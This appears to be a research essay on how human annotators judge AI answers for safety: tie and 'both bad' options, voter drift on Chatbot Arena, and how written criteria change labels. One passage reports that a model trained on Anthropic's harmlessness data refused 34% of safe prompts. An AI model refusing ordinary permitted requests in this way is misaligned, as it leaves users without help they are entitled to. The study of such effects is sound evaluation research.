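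Elkjær and Wlezien tested that advice again online. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and showed a random half of them a "don't know" button. People with the button declined to answer 15% of the time, and 38.5% of them pressed it on the estate tax. Those who did answer felt surer of their answers than people without the button.

On average, the button moved the balance of opinion by only one percentage point, which could be chance. It had more effect on people who knew little about politics. Without the button, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. With it, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. This fits the idea that forced answers were often guesses, which pull any result towards 50–50. The pattern appeared on five of the eight questions, though not always strongly. Well-informed people also used the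 button, on about one question in ten, but their balance of opinion hardly changed on those five questions. Some of them may have had opinions they didn't bother to give.

Everyone in the study was also allowed to skip questions, but the group without a "don't know" button did so only 10 times in 19,240 answers. In annotation projects, telling people in the instructions that they may skip is therefore not an adequate replacement for a visible button.

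Workers in the search experiment showed little sign of laziness. Those with a tie button spent about as long on each pair as those without one. Workers also faced a ban if they failed too many test questions, which gave them a reason to pay attention that survey respondents don't have.

### Do people opt out when they should?

Taste tests have the opposite problem, because people claim preferences they can't really have. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, studied over 2,000 consumers' answers about supposedly identical products. A "no preference" button doesn't fully solve this, since relatively few consumers use it even when the two samples are the same (Compusense, *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, 2015). Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020), in *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference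 tests*, also treat the tendency to name a favourite as a known bias that inflates the number of preferences. One plausible reason is that people given two samples assume they must differ.

Some people state a preference even between identical products. To correct for this, the food researchers Ennis and Ennis proposed in 2012 that each product category should have an "identicality norm", the share of people who do so. If the norm for milk is 80%, then 80% of people stating a preference between two milks being compared is no evidence of a difference. According to *Paired preference data with a no preference option*, the test that Ennis and Ennis suggested finds too many false differences unless the norm comes from a very large sample.

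The method doesn't transfer directly to AI answers, because an annotator will notice that two texts are identical, while a taster may not notice that two milks are. A closer equivalent would be two answers with the same content in different words. If annotators often stated a preference between those, that would suggest they were voting on style.

### Why do people decline to choose?

People who use an opt-out honestly may still mean different things by it. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, distinguishes indifference, where a person doesn't mind which option they get, from indecision, where they aren't ready to commit. In seven studies of shopping decisions, people put off choosing more often when the options were close in overall attractiveness. The effect was much weaker after participants had practised trading product features against money.

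For safety labels, indecision is probably more interesting than a real tie. An annotator who sees that one answer gives more dangerous detail and the other encourages the user more warmly may not know which matters more, even though they don't consider the answers equal. If Dhar's result carries over, practice or guidance on how to weigh such features would reduce opt-outs from indecision but not those from real ties.

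"Don't know" answers in surveys are similarly ambiguous. *Scale sensitive response behavior* lists five reasons for choosing "don't know" apart from ignorance: mixed feelings, a neutral view with no neutral option, failure to understand the question, uncertainty about the scale, and low effort. Annotators in a safety evaluation could choose an undefined "neither" button for any of these reasons, or because both answers are dangerous.

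### Does an opt-out change the other votes?

Two lines of consumer research suggest that an opt-out may change how annotators vote on the remaining pairs, as well as removing the hardest ones.

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) asked participants to choose from 26 sets of two to five headsets. Some had to choose every time, while others could press "I'm not choosing now" at the risk of a small fee. The researchers looked for contradictions, such as choosing headset X when Y was available and later choosing Y when X was available. Among people who had to choose, 57% were fully consistent, compared with 71% of those who could decline. The difference was significant for two experiments together (p = 0.018) but not for either alone.

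Some of that gap in consistency is automatic, since people who skip hard choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test, the gap fell from 14 percentage points to 4. The gap was also concentrated among people who scored as indecisive on a questionnaire. Of the indecisive people, 47% were consistent when forced to choose and 78% when free to decline, while decisive people were about equally consistent either way. In a third experiment, which used lotteries instead of headsets, there was no overall difference.

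Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, found that when people may reject every option, they judge which options are acceptable as well as which is best. They look at each option as a whole instead of comparing options feature by feature, and they give more weight to features that are close to their minimum needs. This changes which option they choose, even if they never reject them all.

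A "both bad" button could change which answer annotators prefer on safety, even when they don't press it. Suppose answer A is clear and helpful but includes one dangerous step, and answer B is clumsy but harmless. An annotator who only compares them may prefer A. An annotator who has the button may first check each answer against a minimum standard, notice the dangerous step and choose B. That might well be an improvement, but it would mean a team couldn't add the button halfway through a project and treat the old and new win rates as one series.

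Researchers who run choice experiments decide whether to let people choose neither option based on the purpose of the study. Campbell and Erdem (2018) note that guidelines generally recommend this opt-out, because forced choices make predictions about what people will buy unreliable if they would really buy nothing. If the aim is only to learn how people trade one feature against another, a forced choice can be enough. Similarly, in safety evaluation, a forced choice may be enough to rank two models, but not to find out whether either is acceptable.

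A compromise would be to ask annotators which answer is safer and then whether that answer is safe enough. If the safer answer fails, so does the other, but the label still records which was less bad. Hung, Liu and Brazell (2026) used a similar format in *A Comparison of Alternative Price Specifications in Conjoint Analysis*, where people picked their favourite product and then said whether they would buy it. People considered their budget only in the second answer, so the format separated what they liked from what they could afford. It also made the estimates 30% more efficient.

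### What carries over to safety judgements?

None of these experiments asked people about the safety of AI answers, and some of the findings transfer better than others. The statistical findings transfer almost automatically. Whatever people are judging, a third label tends to lower kappa, an indifference margin means A can tie with B and B with C without A tying with C, and counting a tie as half a vote for each side shrinks the estimated differences if the model doesn't account for ties.

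Annotators probably also differ in how readily they call a tie, but this may not be their main disagreement. In the study by Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, parents chose opposite winners more often than they split between a tie and a winner, and removing the tie button would not have prevented those opposite choices.

The rate at which people opt out in one setting doesn't predict the rate in another. It ranged from "relatively few" tasters of identical samples to 39% of votes on search results, and from about 6% to 38.5% across questions in a single survey. A safety team therefore can't use any of these figures to judge whether its own annotators use a tie button too much or too little.

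Two findings about behaviour would need to be tested directly in safety annotation. The first is that people use opt-outs to save effort. Annotators who are paid per pair and judge hundreds of pairs have more reason to do this than someone answering eight survey questions, and some may also want to get disturbing material off the screen quickly. The second is that forced votes on near-ties were right 62% of the time in the search experiment. Those workers judged only relevance, whereas a safety annotator may also be reacting to how helpful, polite or well written an answer is. Forced choice would still be better with plentiful votes if the success rate were a little above 50%, but if it were below 50%, more forced votes would make the less safe model look better.

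## What does a "both bad" vote mean, and does its meaning stay the same?

An annotator who declines to name a winner may think any of these things:

- The answers are equal and both good.
- The answers are equal and both bad, because they give the same dangerous help.
- The answers are unequal but both unacceptable. One repeats a slur, say, and the other calls for violence.
- The pair is impossible to judge, because the prompt makes no sense, an answer breaks off halfway or the subject needs an expert.
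- The material is too upsetting or too long to read to the end.

A safety team can conclude that both models failed only from the second and third. The fourth is a reason to repair the prompt or find an expert, and the fifth may be a reason to give the annotator a break. Projects differ in which of these they group under one label.

### Where real instructions draw the lines

In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) had professional annotators compare Aya, a language model covering 101 languages, with two other models. They split the tie label into "both good" and "both bad", added a separate label for incomprehensible prompts, and told annotators to use ties sparingly. The annotators still chose a tie 15% of the time on average, compared with 3% for GPT-4 as a judge. They argued that "both bad" was the right label when two answers were wrong in different ways or didn't address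 the prompt.

Asking annotators for few ties makes sense if a project wants to collect weak preferences. But in a safety study, it would also discourage "both bad" votes, which may be the only record that both models failed. A team could ask annotators to use "both good" sparingly without limiting "both bad". The combined figure of 15% doesn't show how often both answers were bad.

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, counted "both good", "both bad" and evenly split votes all as ties. This suited their aim of finding the better of two models with as few annotations as possible, since a prompt on which both models fail is no more useful for that than one on which both succeed. They therefore showed annotators the pairs with the most dissimilar answers first, which cut ties by up to 54% in the top fifth of the list compared with a random order.

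The same shortcut would be risky in a safety study. If two models give nearly the same dangerous answer, the pair goes to the bottom of the list, and annotators may never see it. Merging the labels also hides any change from "both bad" to "both good".

The wording of the options also affects what a "both bad" vote means. Boubdir and colleagues offered "both good" for answers that followed the guidelines to a similar level, and "both bad" for pairs in which neither answer could do the task or follow the rules. Two equally poor answers fit both descriptions. This did no harm while both labels counted as ties, but anyone who later separated them might find bad pairs labelled "both good".

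Some developers would rather not add a "both bad" button. On the discussion page of Judge Arena, a site for comparing AI judges, a user called ChuckMcSneed asked for one in *Add "both bad" option*. A developer at Atla, the company behind the site, replied that A, B and tie already cover every case, and that "both bad" would lead to "both good", "both mediocre" and so on. Those three buttons do cover every answer to "which is better?", but users wanted a way to mark both judges down. One described two AI judges that both gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to something the user thought deserved a 2.

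The worry about "both mediocre" has some basis, even with more careful labels. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) trained models on principles from Islamic ethics, theology and law, and had three senior scholars compare the answers. The scholars could choose A, B, "Tie" for answers of comparably high quality, or "Both Fail" for answers with serious deficiencies, so neither "Tie" nor "Both Fail" covered two equally mediocre answers.

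Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, used a single label, "Both bad / cannot judge", for wrong answers, malformed answers and items that annotators couldn't judge reliably. On four of their six measures, between 11.2% and 14.4% of pairs got this label. Combining these cases did little harm to their study, because they were only checking whether people agreed with an automatic scorer that had already marked each final answer right or wrong. A safety team usually doesn't have a separate set of marks like this. If 12% of its pairs got this label, both models could have failed on anywhere from 0% to 12% of pairs, and the team wouldn't know whether to fix the models or the prompts.

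*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a test of visual creativity in text-only models, gave annotators a separate flag for items that needed a second look. They explained the flag in a note and still chose A, B or tie where possible. A tie could mean that both answers were strong, that both were weak or that their advantages cancelled out, but annotators could not use it to express uncertainty when one answer had a clear advantage.

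An NVIDIA evaluation tool offers five levels of preference, with a tie in the middle, and separate buttons for marking both outputs as bad and for skipping the pair.

A skip button keeps unread pairs out of the failure count, but skipped pairs are unlikely to be a random sample. Boubdir and colleagues point out that safety work can expose annotators to highly toxic content and do lasting psychological harm. If annotators skip the most graphic answers and the team drops those pairs, both models will look safer than they are. Asking for a one-click reason, such as "can't judge" or "don't want to read this", would at least show how many pairs annotators skipped to avoid reading them.

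| What the annotator thinks | Üstün and colleagues | Sencar and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and good | Both good | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Equal and bad | Both bad | Both Fail | Both bad / cannot judge | Tie |
| Unequal, both unacceptable | Both bad or a winner | Both Fail or a winner | Both bad / cannot judge, or a winner | A winner |
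| Cannot judge | "Incomprehensible prompt", if the prompt is at fault | One of the four labels, plus a comment | Both bad / cannot judge | A flag, plus a label where possible |
| Unwilling to read on | – | – | – | – |

All of these projects measured general quality, so "bad" often meant unhelpful. The Aya annotators counted an answer as bad if it didn't address the prompt, and Boubdir and colleagues put doing the task first among their rules. By either standard, two polite refusals to explain how to build a bomb could be "both bad", although a safety evaluator would want those answers. The failures that Sencar and colleagues' experts saw also included generic refusals to questions the model should have answered. A safety team that uses this option should probably rename it "both unsafe".

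### Three experts, three thresholds

People can apply different thresholds even when they share a written definition. The three scholars in the study by Sencar and colleagues had led the teams that wrote the training data, and all worked from the same guidelines. The table shows how each scholar judged the same 150 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer from a baseline model and one from a model also trained on the scholars' example answers.

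| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Fail | 32.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Tie | 25.3% | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| Baseline better | 7.3% | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| Newly trained model better | 35.3% | 58.0% | 60.7% |
| Newly trained model's share of decisive votes | 83% | 81% | 73% |

Expert 1 rejected both answers about six times as often as expert 3. Yet all three clearly preferred the newly trained model, which won between 73% and 83% of their decisive votes. If each had worked for a different company, the companies would have agreed on the better model and published very different failure rates. (They did not agree closely on individual pairs. Kappa was only 0.18.)

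The rule for combining votes can make just as much difference. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a study of AI systems that question lawyers in the style of particular judges, counted a pair as bad if any annotator marked it bad. Applied to the three experts above, that rule would give a "Both Fail" rate of between 32% and 43%, depending on how much their votes overlapped. A majority rule would give at most 11%, because every majority would include expert 2 or expert 3.

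An expert's own threshold for failing an answer may also shift with the answer shown beside it. Sencar and colleagues compared the baseline with a third model, which was also trained on the scholars' preferences, and expert 2 marked 21 of the pairs "Both Fail". When the baseline was compared with the second model on the same 21 prompts, expert 2 marked only one pair "Both Fail" and preferred the second model on six. On the other 14, the expert either preferred the baseline's answer or called a tie, the label for two high-quality answers.

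Sencar and colleagues suggest that the third model had become worse on some prompts. That could explain why its answers failed, but not why the baseline's answer failed when compared with one model but tied with or beat the other. Some of the 14 may still be consistent, since an answer can win without being acceptable. The baseline might also have generated new answers for the second comparison, although the paper's length statistics suggest one answer per prompt. Expert 1 was much steadier, repeating the "Both Fail" verdict on 38 of 47 prompts.

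### The same models, judged a year apart

Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes from 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024 to test whether the threshold for a "both bad" vote changes over time. The site had added its "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023.

The difficulty is that the models on the site kept changing. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only votes between two "frozen" models. These were either dated versions that a company publishes as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, or models with fixed public weights. They excluded names that could point to a newer model later on. This left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of models. They then fitted the equation

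both bad = α(pair) + β × months since May 2023 + error

where "both bad" is 1 if the voter rejected both answers and 0 otherwise. The term α(pair) is the usual rejection rate for those two models, so a weak pair can have a higher rate than a strong one without affecting the result. That leaves β to measure only how votes on the same two models changed from month to month.

The share of "both bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. By August 2024 it was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023 for the same pairs. The increase also appears without a regression. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

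The size of the trend is less certain than its direction. Most of the votes (92%) date from 2024, and the typical vote came from a pair that was on the site for about two months, so the long trend combines many short, overlapping records. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

The site's overall "both bad" rate barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved so much that one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Voters became harsher as the answers improved, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall rate alone did not show the improvement.

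Judgements of which model was better stayed stable in 2024. From January to August, the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by 0.00 points a month, while the "both bad" share rose by 1.91. The 95% confidence interval for the stronger model's share allows a total change of about two points in either direction, whereas the "both bad" share rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models, and then partly recovered.

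The extra "both bad" votes almost entirely replaced decisive votes, and ties hardly changed. A site that collects the same number of votes each month therefore gets fewer votes that help it rank models.

### Was it really the voters?

In the threshold model, a fixed pair can get more "both bad" votes because voters demand more, they notice more flaws, or the answers got worse. Chen and colleagues checked whether the answers had got worse and whether the mix of voters had changed.

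| Possible explanation | Votes or method used in the test | Rise in "both bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Harder prompts | Adjusted for language, code, maths, difficulty and conversation length | 1.57 |
| Harder prompts | Only easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
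| Changes in how companies ran the models | Only models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
| A redesigned voting page | Only trends between major page changes | 2.61 |
| A redesigned voting page | Only trends between any two page changes | 1.03 |
| Different voters | The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Different voters | The same voter on the same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 |

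The rise appears in every row. New voters were harsher too, as their first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both bad" for each month later that they arrived. But voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher on the next pair. This suggests that standards rise slowly with experience, not after a single impressive answer.

I find a change in the prompts the hardest explanation to rule out. The log has no prompt text, only tags for things like complexity and domain knowledge, and people who have learned what AI can do may ask for more in ways the tags don't capture. Prompts that recur often on the site would be a better test, but they had too few votes for a precise estimate (1.61 points a month, with a standard error of 0.96). Chen and colleagues calculated that unrecorded features of the prompts, if they biased the trend as much as the recorded ones, could erase it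 only if prompts explained about twelve times as much of the variation in votes as the recorded features do. That seems unlikely but possible.

"The same voter" is also approximate. The log identifies voters by network address, so everyone in an office may count as one voter, and one person with a phone and a laptop may count as two. People who chose to come back month after month also may not be typical of Arena's visitors, let alone the general public.

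The cause is less certain than the drift. Chen and colleagues think better AI raised people's expectations, which fits the data. But the average quality of models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit equally well. The data also can't distinguish a higher threshold from closer reading.

Finally, these were votes on general quality, which are weak evidence of how people judge danger. The rise was about the same after Chen and colleagues removed conversations with a refusal (1.60 points a month), so growing impatience with refusals doesn't explain it. Safety annotators might become stricter as they learn to spot subtle harm, or more lenient as they get used to shocking material. Ratings can become more lenient, as in an online labour market cited by Chen and colleagues, where average scores rose sharply without a matching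 rise in quality.

The drift may not have continued at the same pace after August 2024, but Arena still seems to have the "both bad" button. The website Botnation, in a description of Arena with figures from July 2026, lists the options as the better answer, a tie or both bad. This account is second-hand, but it matches the four buttons in the older votes.

### Correcting the drift with frozen references

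If voters become harsher towards all models at about the same rate, an evaluator can measure the change on some models and subtract it from the votes on others. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they used only the pairs without that model to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month. They then subtracted those monthly changes from the votes on the model's own pairs.

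Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, although none had changed. The correction reduced the average rise in their "both bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so some drift remained.

A safety team could do the same with a set of saved prompts and answers that annotators judge again in every round. This would be a stricter reference than Arena's, which fixed the models but not the prompts. Suppose the "both unsafe" rate for a team's new models was 15% in January and 18% in July, while the rate on the saved set rose from 20% to 26%. Subtracting the 6-point drift lowers July's rate to 12%, so safety improved by 3 points rather than declining by 3.

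The reference set needs many votes. With 200 independent votes in each round, chance alone could move the rate by about 8 points, which is more than the 6-point drift in the example. With 2,000 votes in each round, chance would account for less than 3 points.

Subtraction also assumes that drift adds the same number of points to every rate. This was roughly true on Arena, where rates rose 1.63 points a month for the weakest third of pairs (average rate 20.4%) and 1.75 points for the strongest third (14.5%). It can't hold for very low rates, because subtracting 6 points from a "both unsafe" rate of 2% gives a negative number. A team with rates that low would do better to choose saved pairs with similarly low rates, or to have today's annotators rejudge the old models' answers alongside those of the new models.

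Chen and colleagues add that evaluators shouldn't always remove the drift. If users' needs have really grown, a measure of current satisfaction ought to reflect that, so they recommend publishing both the raw and the corrected figures. Likewise, if safety annotators have become stricter because they now understand a danger better, the old standard was too lenient, and the raw July figure may be the better guide to whether a model is ready for release. The corrected figure is still the right one for judging whether the models improved.

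### Comparing rates across teams and dates

Two teams' "both bad" rates can differ for reasons unrelated to their models. At the pace Chen and colleagues found, five months between two evaluations would add about 8.6 points to the difference. The three experts' rates differed by up to 27 points on identical answers. Counting "cannot judge" votes as "both bad", or letting a single vote decide, can increase the difference further.

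The "both bad" rate also depends on the opponent, because both answers have to fail. Suppose two teams test the same model, which gives unsafe answers to 20% of prompts. One team pairs it with a model that fails on 50% of prompts and the other with a model that fails on 5%. If the failures are independent, the first team will get two unsafe answers on 10% of prompts, and the second on 1%. The rate therefore describes a pair of models, and a team that wants to track one model over time has to keep the opponent the same.

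Comparisons within a single round are much more reliable. If the same annotators judge several new models against the same opponent, on the same prompts and in the same weeks, a strict or drifting threshold affects all the models. It will still change the size of the gaps between their rates, but a large gap is more likely to come from the models than from the annotators.

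## How much do written judging criteria change the labels?

Annotators apply different thresholds partly because many projects don't specify one. The reviewers in OpenAI's comparison had no safety policy, and Anthropic's red-teaming workers had no definition of "harmful". Written criteria replace these private standards with a shared one. Detailed criteria, at least, can make annotators agree far more often, but that agreement doesn't show that the criteria are good.

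### What "safer" leaves open

An annotator told only to pick the safer answer has to settle at least four questions alone.

Annotators have to weigh severity against likelihood. Suppose a user asks for help with back pain. Answer A recommends an exercise that gives one person in three a week of extra pain. Answer B recommends a drug combination that causes dangerous bleeding in one person in 10,000. If an annotator thinks the bleeding is 5,000 times as bad as the week of pain, B's expected harm is equivalent to 0.5 weeks of pain against A's 0.33, so they should call A safer. If they think it is only 2,000 times as bad, B's expected harm falls to 0.2 and they should call B safer. Few annotators will do this calculation, but whichever answer they choose implies a judgment about how much worse the bleeding is.

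Annotators also have to decide whose harm counts. If a parent asks how to secretly track a teenager's phone, a detailed answer may reassure the parent but harm the teenager.

Refusals are also hard to judge, because they contain no dangerous instructions but can withhold instructions someone needs, such as what to do after swallowing the wrong medicine. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of how models handle South Asian languages, gives annotators a "refusal" label separate from "safe" and "unsafe". A pairwise vote has no separate label for refusals, so annotators must decide whether the refusal wins, loses or ties.

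Finally, an annotator can judge a partly helpful answer as a whole or by its worst step, such as a dangerous tenth step after nine sound ones.

### What filled the gap in Anthropic's data

Anthropic's workers picked the more harmful of two replies, which made the other reply the "harmless" one in the data. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited about 4,200 of these supposedly harmless conversations, a tenth of the total. They sorted them into three groups:

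- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The model refused for safety reasons, or explained why the request was harmful.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The model failed to perform. It produced nonsense, misunderstood the request or repeated it.
- **Harmful (43.7%).** The model did what the attacker wanted or voiced harmful opinions about minorities. The reply won only because the other one was worse.

The workers who picked garbled replies were applying the criterion correctly. They had to judge only harm, and a string of punctuation marks is harmless. The criterion was incomplete because it didn't require a safe answer to make sense.

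Models trained on the data seem to have learned this. When the auditors trained GPT-2 Large, a small, old model, on the full dataset, the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its test answers, against 0.1% for a copy trained only on the helpfulness data. The refusal rate rose to 61% on unsafe prompts, but to 34% on safe ones too. The auditors counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the refusal rates include some answers that were merely confused.

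Better criteria would have helped less with the harmful group. If the workers' choices were right, both replies were harmful in nearly 44% of pairs, which is in line with Yeh and colleagues' relabelling. Clearer definitions would not have helped the workers label those pairs, because they had no "both bad" button.

The missing definition also affected what workers asked. Many tried to get the model to produce racist language, violent content or help with theft. Others asked what it would write with alphabet soup, or whether time flows only forward. Comparisons from both kinds of conversation count equally in the data.

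The audit is limited because the researchers who ran it did the labelling themselves, and only one person read each conversation. They also accepted the workers' view of which prompts were attacks, including the alphabet soup question. An ordinary answer to that question doesn't fit any of the three groups well, and some answers like it may have been labelled "harmful".

### Personal judgement, a short definition and full guidelines

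The clearest experiment on written criteria comes from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 UK crowdworkers to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but with different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
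| Apply a short definition: abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed written criteria and set your own feelings aside | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines made a large difference, but the short definition made none. People given the short definition also disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their own opinion. They probably used their own judgement, because a definition that relies on the word "abusive" largely leaves readers to decide what counts as abusive.

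Together, the kappas and agreement rates imply that one label, either "hateful" or "not hateful", made up about 80% of all labels in each group, although half of the posts had originally been labelled hateful. Which label it was can't be determined from these figures. If it was the same one in every group, the guidelines changed which posts people called hateful much more than how many.

Röttger and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by using only posts that had split an earlier panel of three annotators two to one. They also put equal numbers of men and women in each group to encourage disagreement. They note that people can agree closely with minimal guidelines when a dataset contains only clear cases. Guidelines should therefore increase agreement less on ordinary safety data, where many answers are obviously fine.

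The bigger limitation for pairwise evaluation is that the crowdworkers labelled single posts, not pairs. Annotators need a threshold to label a single post but not to make a forced choice between two answers. Guidelines that set the threshold should therefore help most with "both bad" votes. Forced choices benefit only from guidelines on how to weigh one harm against another, which the experiment didn't test separately.

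Evidence from experts is less encouraging. The scholars in Sencar and colleagues' study shared guidelines but didn't come close to agreeing on individual pairs, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports poor agreement among psychiatrists who shared a rubric. One plausible reason is that experts have firm professional views and are less willing than crowdworkers to set them aside. Their guidelines may also have left more to individual judgment.

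### Sparrow's 23 rules

A team can divide a long definition of harm into short rules and ask raters about each one. DeepMind did this for Sparrow, a chatbot that Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Sparrow had 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Each could be understood on its own, and some had an exception. The rule against financial advice, for example, allowed general questions about investment.

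Raters did two separate tasks. In one, they read several possible replies and picked the best. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to make the model break it, and then judged whether it had. Raters therefore used the rules to make absolute judgments about the model's behavior, not to choose between replies.

To find out whether specific rules worked better than a general one, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot. In about half, raters tried to make it break one specific rule. In the rest, they worked with a general rule against any statement that could be considered harmful, with the specific rules listed as examples. Raters then judged every conversation again under all the rules, with two people per rule.

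Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (interpreted much like kappa), was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general rule. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46, narrowly avoid overlapping. Some of the gap may come from the method. Each rater judged at most five rules per conversation, so the "any specific rule" verdict could combine several people's answers, and combined answers tend to be more consistent than one person's.

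Specific rules also directed raters to problems they would otherwise have missed. Raters with the general rule seldom tried to get financial advice out of the model, even though a rule about it was on their list. The specific rules also produced better training data. A classifier that took one rule at a time detected violations more accurately than a single "harmful or not" classifier trained on the same conversations, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Trained on half the data, the rule-by-rule classifier still scored 0.81.

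But at least 19 of 566 conversations under the general rule, or about 3%, contained harms that no specific rule covered, all of them dangerous information or misinformation. This is a good reason to end any list of rules with one open question.

The main drawback is the labour required. At five rules per person, it takes five people to check one answer against 23 rules, or ten if each rule needs two opinions. But a team that records the result for each rule separately can later change how much each rule counts without collecting new labels. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) extends this approach by writing a separate rubric for every prompt. A language model acting as judge answers yes-or-no safety questions, notes its evidence and any exemption, and separately scores usefulness from 0 to 3.

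### Five questions about the same pair

Annotators can also compare two answers on each criterion separately. In *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), 15 experienced annotators compared 1,242 pairs of answers on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each criterion, the annotator chose A, B, both good or both bad, and explained the choice in writing. The instructions were to judge each criterion without regard to the others.

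Separate votes on relevance, safety and overall quality let an annotator record that A is more relevant, B is less harmful and A is better overall. A single "which is better?" vote would record only the overall preference. Separate votes also show which criterion a "both bad" vote refers to, so two polite refusals can be marked "both bad" on relevance and "both good" on safety.

The project used the labels to test systems that predict human choices. The winning system, built on a very small language model, correctly predicted 94% of safety labels but only 39% of overall quality labels. The most likely explanation is that almost all pairs got the same safety label, presumably "both good", because most prompts were ordinary requests.

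Separating safety from helpfulness doesn't define safety, however. The annotators' safety question, "Which response is less harmful?", leaves open how to weigh severity, likelihood and the people at risk. If the hate speech result carries over, a one-line question like this does little to improve agreement. The overview doesn't report agreement on any of the five criteria, so it doesn't show whether the result carries over.

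### Agreement is not correctness

Kappa measures whether people apply the same rule, so it can be high even when the rule is bad. For example, if a guideline said "the shorter answer is always safer", annotators would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would be worthless as judgments of safety.

Röttger and colleagues accept this, and don't recommend guidelines for every purpose. They distinguish *descriptive* annotation, which surveys what people believe, from *prescriptive* annotation, which applies one belief consistently. A company checking whether a model follows its policy needs prescriptive annotation, while a researcher studying what the public considers dangerous needs descriptive annotation. They warn against not choosing between the two, because the labels then neither measure opinion nor reflect a consistent standard. A proper survey also needs dozens or hundreds of people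 per item, and OpenAI's comparison had far fewer reviewers per pair.

The case against guidelines is that somebody, usually the developer, has to choose the belief annotators must apply. Annotators who disagree with it then have to vote against their own judgement, and the data doesn't record their disagreement. Such differences are common. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), culture affects safety labels even in datasets not designed to bring out cultural disagreement.

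The reply is that labels without guidelines also contain value judgements, which outsiders can't inspect. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure them. They took 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful", and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, decide which answer in each pair followed each principle better, or that neither did. Every pair then falls into one of three cases:

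- **Consensus.** At least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict.** Some principles favour A and others favour B.
- **Indifference.** No principle favours either answer.

Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In those pairs, the human labels in Anthropic's data most often matched the principles of rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and least often matched those of being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. The labels therefore follow a rough order of priority that nobody wrote down or approved.

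In Anthropic's data, human labels went against the principles in 28.9% of the cases where the principles agreed. In PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset, the figure was 14.4% for general preference, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong because the annotators had never seen the 21 principles and GPT-4o decided what each one required. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, two other leading models of the time, went against the same consensus in 9.3% and 15.6% of cases on Anthropic's data. Some of the apparent arbitrariness in the human labels is therefore probably disagreement with GPT-4o's reading of the principles.

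The three cases are still useful for deciding what a guideline should contain. An order of priority settles conflicts, and a rule for ties covers indifference. If annotators go against a real consensus, they may need better training, or the principles may be wrong. Adding principles reduces indifference but is likely to create more conflict.

### Unclear wording or two real considerations?

Annotators can disagree because a criterion is vague, or because two clear criteria support different labels. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these causes by having several judges answer a yes-or-no question for every criterion on every item. If the votes on one criterion often split almost evenly, its wording is probably unclear. If judges agree that an item meets several criteria from different categories, the item fits more than one category, and forcing it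 into one creates the disagreement.

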